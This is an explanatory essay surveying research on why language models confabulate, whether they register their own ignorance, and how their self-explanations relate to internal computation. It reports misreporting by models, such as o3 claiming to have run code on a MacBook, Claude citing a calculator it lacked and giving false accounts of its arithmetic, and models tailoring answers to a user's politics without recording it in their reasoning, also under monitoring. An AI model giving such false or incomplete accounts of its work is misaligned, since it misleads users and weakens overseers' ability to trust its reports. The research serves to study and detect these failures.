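A defender can reply that training rewards general habits, not particular sentences. An answer that describes how the model checked its work looks more reliable than one that doesn't, and a grader often can't see whether the check took place, so training would favour claims of checking. Once o3 has written that it ran the code, and a user asks where, the most plausible continuation names a computer. Phan proposes a similar mechanism, in which each confident statement makes further confident statements more likely. The next word becomes more predictable, but the model's uncertainty about the facts stays the same, so it would give a different story if asked again. Phan says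 the proposal's core predictions are untested. The reward might explain the claim to have checked, but this defence still needs the persona view to explain the MacBook, which presumably comes from text by programmers who own one.

It is unclear how general such habits are. Shi and colleagues' models learned to decline mathematics problems and then declined factual questions too. But when OpenAI trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks, the model's results improved far more on tests with deleted images than on a varied set of unanswerable questions. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same programming tasks, but reward one copy's claims to have run the code only when the logs record the run. If the habit is general, that copy should also be less likely to invent a pet, a breakup or a childhood when a user shares a personal story and asks for one in return.

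## The view that separate mechanisms inside the model produce them

Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, compares a language model to a book. If page five says the best food is pizza and page 17 says it is pasta, it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* quotes the comparison from MIT Technology Review. It fits the view that a model uses partly separate computations to answer questions, judge statements and explain itself, and that nothing forces the results to agree.

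On this view, one computation in the Lisbon chatbot produced the disclaimer about having no preferences, another produced the liking for Porto, and nothing compared the two. Separate computations would also have produced its general statement about honesty and its advice about the awful dinner, again with no comparison between them. The view also covers a kind of confabulation that the invented book doesn't illustrate, in which a model reaches an answer one way and then gives a false account of how it got there.

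### Judging that a banana is yellow

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which Batson co-wrote, reports an experiment that fits his description. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the color of a banana is yellow, and it answered "Yes". When they changed yellow to red, it answered "No". They had expected the model to recall the color of a banana and compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

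The answer depended instead on attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. Some heads responded when the color suited the banana, and others when it didn't. The researchers kept the question about yellow but weakened a representation of yellow and strengthened one of red in the activations these heads read. The model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

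The same heads helped the model judge whether 18 + 5 = 23, again with no clear sign that it first worked out the sum. Kamath and colleagues compare this to how a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without multiplying.

The Decoder's article states that the mechanisms for knowing a banana's color and for confirming the statement about it aren't connected. That claim is stronger than the conclusion Kamath and colleagues reach, which they call preliminary. Failing to find the recall step doesn't show that recall and judgement share nothing. Both have to start from the word "banana", for example.

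Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found a clearer split between checking and calculating in four small open models. They gave the models worked sums containing mistakes, such as 5 + 8 = 16. The attention heads that detected the mistakes were mostly in the middle layers and compared the numbers in the text. Most of the adding took place in later layers, so the check ran before the model had fully worked out the right answer. When the researchers fed activations from the later layers back into earlier ones, the models became much better at detecting errors.

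This is some of the best evidence for the view, because adding the missing connection changed the behavior. But the experiments used single-digit sums and models with fewer than four billion parameters, and larger models may be organized differently.

A split like this could explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 3 + 5 = 8. The model may have computed the sum correctly while a faulty check produced the "No". But Haiku had already written in its chain of thought that the sum was correct, so the check would also have had to override that statement.

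### Two ways of adding 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any working. The model follows two paths at once. One adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets a total near 92. The other finds only the last digit, which must be 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

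The researchers then asked the model how it had done the sum. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. But when the researchers traced the sum in the same conversation, they found the two paths again.

Lindsey and colleagues think that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which describe carrying, and it learned to add because training strengthened whatever computation gave the right result. Training did not require the explanation to match the computation.

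The model also uses the last-digit path outside chat arithmetic, in settings where no one would think to ask it for an explanation. The same feature was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year became 1998.

The model's account of carrying the 1 is a confabulation, since it implies knowledge of its own working that the model apparently lacks. The persona view can explain why the model describes carrying, because a person who had just done the sum would probably describe it that way. The separate paths explain why the model doesn't correct this description.

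### How researchers trace a circuit

Most neurons in a model respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a more readable stand-in for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The stand-in has 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature strengthens or weakens later ones. They then discard the weaker links and group similar features, which leaves a diagram of the main steps from the prompt to the answer.

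The diagram describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the researchers suppress or swap features in the real model and see whether the answer changes as predicted. For example, the diagram for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas had a step for Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

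Lindsey and colleagues say that this method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. It also took each attention head's attention pattern as given, without explaining it. Kamath and colleagues' later method partly fills that gap. The published examples are the successes, so they show that separate paths exist but not what share of a model's behavior depends on them.

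The researchers found several paths at work on almost every prompt they investigated. Some of these competed. For example, one path promoted refusing a harmful request while another promoted complying. This suggests that parallel computation is normal. Since most replies are still coherent, parallel paths alone can't be enough to produce a contradiction. Anyone who holds this view still has to explain why the paths disagree in one conversation and not in another.

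### Reasons that never reach the written reasoning

The steps a model writes in a chain of thought before it answers can also misrepresent its computation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, although the model can't compute this cosine directly. When the user said they had worked out by hand that the answer was 4, the model divided 4 by 5 internally and presented 0.8 as the cosine. In another version, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. When the problem used the square root of 0.64, which the model could compute, the written steps matched the circuit.

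Researchers usually look for such omissions by planting a hint. In the version *CRoS* (2026) describes, they take questions a model answers correctly, add a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to that answer. They then count how often the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

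*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test on 15 open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. In one scenario, a county board had to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model received information suggesting that the user was liberal or conservative. This information came in the user's message or through a tool, such as one that retrieves emails. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as a browsing history, from which the model had to infer the user's politics.

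The researchers took the answers that sided with the user and counted how often the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded one less often when the information came through a tool than when the same words came in a message, with differences from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. They also recorded one less often when they had to infer the user's preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between tool and message by at most 7 points.

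To find how often models tailored their answers silently, the researchers used

silent tailoring = share of answers siding with the user × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half of all answers side with the user and 40% of those record the decision, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the user's preference without recording the decision. The share siding with the user ranged from 43% to 58% across the test's conditions. Some of these answers would probably have taken that side anyway, so there was no decision to record. The two AI judges also gave different absolute rates, but both found the same gap between tools and messages, so that comparison is more reliable than any single rate.

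An omission of this kind fits the idea that answering and explaining are partly separate, but it could also have another cause. Training may have taught the model to mention what users tell it and leave out what it finds in their files. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. In other cases, models keep reasoning long after settling on an answer. The mismatch between a model's explanation and how it reached its answer should therefore be worst on easy questions like 36 + 59, where the model doesn't need to write anything down.

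### Writing an example and then rejecting it

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether models apply a concept the same way when they produce something and when they judge it. For instance, they asked ten models from five companies to write an example with certain properties, then asked each model whether its own example had those properties. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line in a soccer stadium and listed its attributes, then rejected its own description when asked to check it.

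The tests covered 491 concepts from general knowledge, medicine, finance and office work. Since a model can agree with itself by chance, the researchers adjusted each score:

adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On a yes-or-no check, where chance is 50%, a model that agrees with itself 80% of the time scores (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. Models averaged 0.89 when they judged a single valid example they had written, but 0.60 when they judged a list of examples. Repeating a test with the same prompts gave the same result about 92% of the time, so random sampling explains only a little of the disagreement.

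These results show that a model can fail to apply a concept consistently, but they don't show why. Two separate mechanisms might produce conflicting answers, or a single mechanism might respond differently to the two prompts. A model could also score well by approving whatever it reads.

The last possibility matters for the study's second finding. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes that doctors had identified in medical answers, even after accounting for the models' medical knowledge. The link became much weaker when the researchers left out one test, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. The link held across models, but within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it. Because the study covered only ten models and didn't experimentally change their consistency,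 it is weak evidence that consistency itself causes errors, but it is a good reason not to treat a model's agreement with itself as a sign of accuracy.

### Stockings, detergent and the reasons people give

People also misreport why they do things. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the best-known evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The rightmost pair was the choice of 40% of shoppers, and the leftmost of only 12%. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

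In another experiment, students memorized pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across a set of such pairs, the rate of expected answers doubled from 10% to 20%. The students said they named Tide because it was the best-known brand or because their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often don't observe the causes of their behavior and offer whatever cause seems plausible, much as an outsider would.

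Claude's story about carrying the 1 looks very similar to the shoppers' explanations. It is a plausible account of how someone might add, but it has little to do with how Claude added. The evidence is different, though, because Lindsey and colleagues traced a single answer inside the model that gave the explanation. Among the shoppers, the effect of position showed up only in the percentages for the whole group, so no individual could have noticed it, and some may have chosen for the reasons they gave.

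The comparison also fails because Claude explains itself with a theory about people. A shopper who guesses at her motives applies such a theory to a person, and it is often right. Someone who says they carried the 1 usually did, since people tend to do written sums in deliberate steps. Claude applies the same theory to a machine that adds in another way, so its explanations of its own working might be wrong in many cases where a person's would be right.

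### A workspace that several processes share

The human brain also contains many specialized processes, yet people still give fairly coherent accounts of themselves. One theory, described by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), is that processes such as vision and movement run largely independently but share a channel called a global workspace. The brain selects one piece of information at a time and makes it available through this channel to all of them, including those that produce speech. If models have something similar, their self-reports could have a common source even if particular tasks use separate paths.

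*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study by Anthropic researchers, reports evidence for such a channel. The researchers looked for directions in the activations that, on average across a thousand texts, make a model more likely to produce a given word later. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at a time. When the researchers suppressed them, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. The representations a model can put into words therefore seem to be the ones it uses to reason silently.

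A training experiment gives more direct evidence that how a model talks about principles is connected to how it acts. Researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behavior also improved when nobody interrupted, although they never trained it on how to behave then. Removing the representations it had learned in this training largely reversed the improvement. If talk and action were entirely separate, the training should have changed only what the model said about principles.

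The study also found that much automatic processing happens outside the shared representations. The two paths for adding 36 and 59 might be part of that processing. If so, the model would have no access to them when explaining the sum and would describe the schoolbook method instead, which would reconcile the two findings. But a shared workspace does not by itself amount to a self-model. After post-training, the workspace does contain reactions from the Assistant's point of view, but only introspection experiments can test whether what a model says about itself depends on these states.

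### Training replies to agree

Developers could also try to make a model's replies agree by training for it. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that standard training allows contradictions because it evaluates each reply on its own. They propose adding a term that scores related replies together, so that training maximizes

*L* + *λ* × average of *φ*(*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂)

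Here *L* is the usual training objective, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two related prompts, and *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the model's replies. The function *φ* is 0 when the replies are consistent and −1 when they aren't, and *λ* is the weight given to consistency.

Suppose one prompt asks the Lisbon chatbot whether honesty matters more than kindness, and the other asks for advice about the awful dinner. A developer counts the replies as consistent if both favor honesty or both favor kindness. The table uses invented percentages to show how training could raise the score.

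| | Ranks honesty first | Advises honesty | Replies agree | Average *φ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 20% | 26% | −0.74 |
| If the advice changes | 90% | 90% | 82% | −0.18 |
| If the stated priority changes | 10% | 20% | 74% | −0.26 |

The first agreement figure is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%. Either change removes most of the penalty, so the consistency term does little to determine whether the chatbot becomes more honest or merely stops claiming to be honest. The rest of the training determines that. The developer has also assumed that the two replies should match, but someone might reasonably put honesty first and still make an exception for dinner.

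Pres and colleagues consider it useful to train a model's descriptions to fit its behavior, and also to train its behavior to fit its descriptions. The first kind of training could in principle replace the story about carrying the 1 with a true account of the two paths. They cite earlier work in which researchers trained models to explain how changes to their own activations would alter their output. The second kind can be used to make a model act on a priority it has stated.

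They acknowledge that a model might avoid contradicting itself by giving vague or overcautious answers, and that forcing its replies to agree could make it rigid where context should matter. They also cite experiments in which consistency training made sycophancy worse. They suggest combining the consistency term with ordinary rewards for helpful and specific answers. How much ability a model would lose is still an open question.

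Successfully training a model to be consistent wouldn't refute the view that the mechanisms are separate, because training can make two independent computations give matching results. A more informative test is whether a model trained on some kinds of consistency also becomes more consistent in ways its training didn't cover, as Pres and colleagues hope. That would be easier to explain if the replies drew on something shared. If each pair of mechanisms had to be trained separately, Batson's comparison to a book would fit better.

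## Whether a fabricating model registers that it does not know

When the Lisbon chatbot recommended *The Seven Stairways*, its activations may have differed in some regular way from those behind a recommendation of a real book. If so, the model had a signal of its own ignorance that did not change the reply. Otherwise, it could have avoided the fabrication only by declining to recommend real books as well.

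If a model fabricates despite an internal signal that it does not know, training is the more likely cause, because grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" teaches a model to answer regardless of what its activations indicate. That result would also fit the view that separate mechanisms are at work, with one part of the model detecting the gap and another writing the reply. If there is no signal, the cause more likely lies in pre-training, and changing the reward would help only if it also led the model to develop one. The persona view is harder to test this way, because a model playing a confident character could fabricate with or without the signal.

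### Familiar names with no facts behind them

Lindsey and colleagues looked for such a signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku by asking about Michael Batkin, a name the model had no information about. Without chat formatting, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When they asked in a chat which sport he plays, the reply was an apology and a statement that the model could find no record of him.

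The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format alone activated these features, so this model declines by default in a chat. Features for unfamiliar names also activated them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

Steering mostly confirmed this account. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they weakened them during the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies like "Hypothetical". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make it decline the Jordan question, and most effects needed unusually strong steering. Lindsey and colleagues think they have found only part of the mechanism.

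The same features help explain a fabrication that occurred without steering. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. It declined when asked for one by Josh Batson. The known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined the Karpathy question too. Recognizing the name seems to have turned off the refusal, although the model had no correct title ready.

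The invented Lisbon book could have the same cause. The user named only Lisbon, which any model recognizes, and the model produced the unfamiliar title only after it had started answering.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature in Gemma responded to known names such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to unknown names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

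They then put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model decline nearly all of them, and removing that direction from its parameters made it refuse much less often. Adding the known-name direction lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but in one case it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. These directions came from the base model, so pre-training had already produced the distinction between known and unknown names, and post-training seems to have connected it to refusals.

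A model can be familiar with an entity and still get a fact about it wrong. The blog post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when answering questions in Arabic. Steering worked on this false answer as it did on true ones.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal closer to real uncertainty. They set the refusals aside and compared the right and wrong answers of an earlier Gemma chat model. One feature tended to be more active just before the wrong answers, and would pick out the wrong answer from a random pair of one right and one wrong about 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. It also responded to ordinary text about things nobody knows, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". Since the model had answered all of these questions, this looks like a signal that the model did not use. The evidence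 is only correlational, however, because the steering experiments used the name directions rather than this feature.

A second blog post, *Abstention geometry: knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, similarly reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to decline to answer. The post borrows the theological term "vincible ignorance" for someone who knows the right thing to do and does otherwise.

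### A model that answers by default

Not every model refuses by default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The model got 30% right and 51% wrong, and declined 19%. Every refusal was on a question about events after the model's supposed training cutoff, and nearly all of those questions named a year. On the 296 questions about older facts, it gave 156 wrong answers and never declined.

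Kazei searched 32,768 features of Qwen for one that marked confabulation and found none, although several marked the polite language of refusals. Kazei takes this to mean that Qwen answers by default, and that it confabulates when it does so without knowing the fact. The search covered one set of features at one layer, and those features captured only about half of the variation in the activations, so a marker could still exist elsewhere.

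Steering Qwen towards refusal changed how its replies began more than how they ended. With fairly strong steering, 97% of the replies that had been wrong now opened with words such as "As of", but only 30% became refusals. The rest still gave an answer. Writing the opening words for the model, without changing its activations, had about the same effect. Steering away from refusal turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers and left 93% of correct answers correct. The steering direction seems to control how a reply opens rather than reflect a general awareness of what the model doesn't know.

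Kazei also raises a problem for the whole line of research. A model trained on text up to 2024 is likely to answer a question that mentions 2025 incorrectly. A classifier that reads the model's activations could therefore predict errors by detecting the year rather than any self-knowledge. To control for this, Kazei compared each such classifier with others given only the question and its category. On PopQA, using Qwen's activations improved the prediction of whether an answer would be right by about 4 percentage points. For Llama 3.2 3B, the gain was about 25 points. The same check would be useful for Ferrando and colleagues' 73% result.

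A Qwen model larger than Llama gained only about 6 points, so size doesn't explain the gap. Kazei's best guess is that post-training does. Llama's developers had looked for questions that their model answered confidently and wrongly, then trained it to decline them, and the published reports on Qwen and Gemma describe nothing similar. If this explanation is right, training can strengthen a signal of ignorance as well as teach a model to act on it. But the model families differ in many other ways, and nobody has yet changed only this stage of training. Kazei also read the activations only before the first word of the reply, so the results would not include a signal that appears later.

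### Neurons that predict fabrication

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons whose activity differs between correct and fabricated answers. They asked six open models each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong, never declining to answer. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of answer apart using as few neurons as possible.

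The classifiers used fewer than one neuron in a thousand. On new answers to trivia questions, they were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. They also worked on most models when the questions were about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". Accuracy on these questions was 97% for Llama 3.3 70B but 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than chance.

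When the researchers amplified these neurons, the models generally became more willing to accept false premises, abandon correct answers under pressure and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues therefore think that the neurons promote compliance in general. If so, they don't register ignorance, though they may help override it. The neurons also predicted errors in the base models, and post-training changed them unusually little. That counts against the idea that post-training rewards created the tendency, though rewards could still have strengthened or weakened it through other parts of the model.

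Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work on two models with four billion parameters. Detection worked again, but intervening had little effect. Switching off nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. In a medical version of Gemma, switching off seven neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions by 0.9 points.

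Accuracy fell, although switching off neurons that cause false answers should have raised it. Part of the fall could come from the model refusing more often, because the scoring counted refusals as errors. Cavus and colleagues also found that 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma were closely correlated with neurons the classifier had not selected. When they refitted the classifier on resampled data, it often chose a different set. The selected neurons are useful for detecting fabrication, but there is little reason to think that fabrication is located in those neurons in particular.

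### Measuring disagreement between answers

Farquhar and colleagues detect confabulation with a measure called semantic entropy, which can be calculated from the text of the model's replies alone.

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with sampling on. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. "Helena Duarte" and "Helena Duarte wrote it" go in the same group.
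3. Work out each group's share of the answers, *p*, and calculate the entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Suppose a user asks ten times who wrote *The Seven Stairways*, and the answers split 4, 3 and 3.

| Author named | Answers | *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helena Duarte | 4 | 0.4 | 0.367 |
| Marta Reis | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Rui Tavora | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |

The last column sums to about 1.09 nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. If all ten answers name Duarte, there is one group with *p* = 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. If the ten answers name ten different authors, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30, the highest value possible with ten answers.

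The method needs grouping because without it, ten wordings of one correct answer would look like ten different answers. But grouping can also go wrong, as it did when a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the software put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 79% of the time. Entropy calculated from the wording alone ranked the two correctly 69% of the time, as did a classifier trained on the models' activations. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split the text into individual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much new answers to those questions varied.

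High entropy shows that the model's probabilities are spread over answers that can't all be true, which isn't quite the same as registering that it doesn't know. A die roll has high entropy too, but nothing in the die represents that uncertainty. The researchers' software compares the ten answers, while a user who asks once gets one answer with no sign of the other nine. But Kazei cites work by Jannik Kossen and colleagues that recovered semantic entropy from activations, which suggests that a single reply can carry some trace of the spread.

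### Inventions that never vary

If a model gives the same fabricated answer every time, the entropy of its answers is zero, just as it is for a well-known fact. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that all ten answers were identical for about 12% of the hallucinations it examined in Llama 3 8B on one set of questions. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain, so that the uncertainty shows up in the entropy.

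Some of this apparent certainty comes from the sampling settings. *HACK* (2025) reports more high-certainty hallucinations in Mistral models at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a false answer has a probability of 80%, a single alternative has 20%, and the choice depends on one token. The chance that ten answers all repeat the false one is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5, without changing the model's parameters, raises the false answer's probability to about 94% and the chance of ten in a row to about 55%.

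A consistent wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), between 10% and 40% of hallucinations were above the threshold for certainty, although the models could answer the same questions correctly. These hallucinations aren't confabulations in the sense used here, because the models had the relevant knowledge.

Kim and colleagues tested whether permission to admit ignorance changes how Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B respond to questions they got wrong. When the instructions asked for only an answer, the models stayed wrong and confident under every rewording on 36% of these questions. When the researchers added a version of the instructions that allowed "I don't know", that figure fell to 4%, and the share of questions on which the models expressed some uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%.

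I think these results are too weak to show that nearly all the stubborn errors came with a usable signal of ignorance. A question left the stubborn group if the model said "I don't know" even once, under any wording. The figures also leave out questions that the models first answered correctly, so they don't show whether the new instruction made the models decline those too. A model that became more cautious about everything would produce a similar drop in stubborn errors. Still, Kim and colleagues found that methods reading a model's internal states detected the stubborn errors better than methods relying on its wording or on disagreement between its answers. That fits a signal of ignorance that is present in the model but doesn't show in its text.

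### Spontaneous and provoked confabulation in a small model

*The Character of Confabulation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adapts Kopelman's two clinical types of confabulation to language models. The paper calls a confabulation spontaneous if it is confident, elaborate and coherent, and provoked if it is a briefer wrong answer. It distinguishes the two by measuring how concentrated the model's token probabilities are, how much the answer elaborates, and how large the gap is between the model's stated and actual confidence.

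The paper applies these to 200 answers to trivia questions from a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters. With reasoning on, the model attempted every question and confabulated on 66% of them (29% spontaneous, 37% provoked). With reasoning off, it declined to answer 69%. Accuracy was 17% with reasoning and 3% without.

With the same parameters, the model mostly declined to answer without reasoning and mostly made things up with it. But it was right so rarely without reasoning that the refusals may have been indiscriminate, so they do not establish that the model registered its ignorance and that reasoning overrode the signal. A better test would check whether the model had declined the questions it later got wrong and attempted the ones it later got right.

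Results from one small model and 200 answers show very little about the systems people use. The automatic labels agreed fairly well with 50 that people assigned by hand (0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the categories are at least usable. The clinical names fit less well, because every answer was a reply to a question and therefore counts as "provoked" under Kopelman's definition.

### Ignored signals, missing signals and lies

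The wrong answers Gemma gave while its uncertainty feature was active are the clearest candidates for errors in which a model had a signal of uncertainty but did not act on it. Many of the stubborn errors that Kim and colleagues reported probably belong in this group, as do some of GPT-5.2's answers about deleted images, since it said more often that the image was missing when the required format allowed it to. Rewarding honest refusals should help in these cases, because the model already has a signal to base a refusal on.

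The Karpathy paper is a mixed case. Claude had a mechanism for declining to answer, but a familiar name switched it off. It apparently had no check on whether it knew the particular fact, so a reward for declining would have to teach it to make that check.

Qwen's errors about older facts fit better with the model lacking a signal that it doesn't know, at least before the first word of its reply. So does Claude's false account of how it adds, since it seems unable to access the steps it used when it explains itself. The invented pets and childhoods are harder to classify. Chen's model almost stopped inventing a past when it was given a rule stating that it had none, but this doesn't show that the model had already registered that fact, because the rule supplied it.

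None of this amounts to lying. A student who guesses in an exam knows that the answer may be wrong but isn't trying to deceive anyone. To show that the Lisbon chatbot lied, researchers would need to find both a purpose for the falsehood and a representation that the book doesn't exist. A signal that the title is unfamiliar would not be specific enough.

Steering could then help distinguish a lie from a careless guess. If researchers strengthened the representation that the book doesn't exist, a model that had merely failed to use it should start admitting that the book isn't real. A lying model might keep recommending the book and add a fake publisher or review quotation to make the lie more convincing.

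## Whether self-descriptions depend on the model's own states

Nearly every chatbot will say, if asked, that it is a language model. This is true, but as Lindsey notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), a model can learn to say it in training without inspecting anything about itself. To count as introspection, a report has to be accurate because it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report.

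The invented pets and childhoods can't depend on the model's own states, because the model has no such past. Other self-descriptions might, such as a chatbot's statements about which model it is, how it would behave under pressure, or what it is currently thinking about. Its name is a label that a company chose, its behaviour under pressure is a pattern across many conversations, and its current thoughts, if that is the right word, are activations that exist while it writes. A model could report one of these well and another very badly.

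### Which model is speaking

Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which AI model they thought they were. The test left out the system prompt, which contains the answer in a normal chat. The models could make several guesses and assign a probability to each. They identified the right family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier (Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, in Claude's case) or their version (Opus 5 or Opus 5.5).

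This is weak evidence about introspection. "Opus 5.5" is a product name, so a model can learn it only from text, not by examining itself.

A model's abilities do belong to it, so it is more surprising when a model misjudges them. Variengien asked models to estimate their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Recent models guessed too low, and Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, gave itself about the same score as Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's smallest tier. Variengien then gave models web access and let them write code to test their abilities, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the changes came from a model working out when its training text ended and assuming that it must be a model released later, which anyone talking to it could also have inferred.

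These models made millions of attempts at very hard tasks during reinforcement learning, yet their self-descriptions don't seem to reflect how well they did. Variengien suspects that the self-descriptions come more from pre-training text about older, weaker models, which would explain why the models' guesses are low. Variengien describes the results as quick, and they cover only two companies' models.

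Some models misidentify even the family they belong to. The blog post *some models don't identify with their official name* reports that 38 of 102 models named a different model as themselves at least once, although nothing in the prompt suggested it. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate, at 77%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misidentified itself only when the prompt was in Chinese, and a name that changes with the language of the question is unlikely to come from self-inspection. The count relied on automatic matching of names in replies and reasoning, so it may include a few false positives.

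Models are also poor at recognising their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models to say who had written various texts, and they rarely beat chance at picking out their own. They attributed 97.7% of the texts to the GPT and Claude families, which had written only 40% of them. Knowing only which chatbots are famous could lead to similar guesses. Most of the models knew which family they belonged to, so they had the information to do better.

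Models get most of their information about their own identity from training or the system prompt. A wrong version number is an ordinary factual error and poor evidence of any deeper confusion.

### Asking a model what it would do

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They used nine public evaluations, on subjects including demographic bias, sycophancy, lying under pressure and blackmail. They tested six small and medium-sized models, and also tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, which made twelve entries in total.

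Each evaluation has a set of conditions, which in the sycophancy evaluation are academic subjects. The researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when the user pushed back. They then asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A model that gives way often in law but rarely in chemistry scores close to 1 if it predicts that pattern, and 0 if its predictions are unrelated to it. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give way in any subject. This prediction scores 0 because it doesn't distinguish between subjects where the model gives way more or less often.

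A positive correlation would not be enough to show self-knowledge, because someone who knows only that chatbots are less reliable on law could predict the same of a particular chatbot. So Blandfort and Pawar also asked the questions about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself. In another control, they gave a model's record to an outside analyst, always Claude Sonnet 4.

| Information given | Model predicting itself | Control |
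|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 (AI agents in general) |
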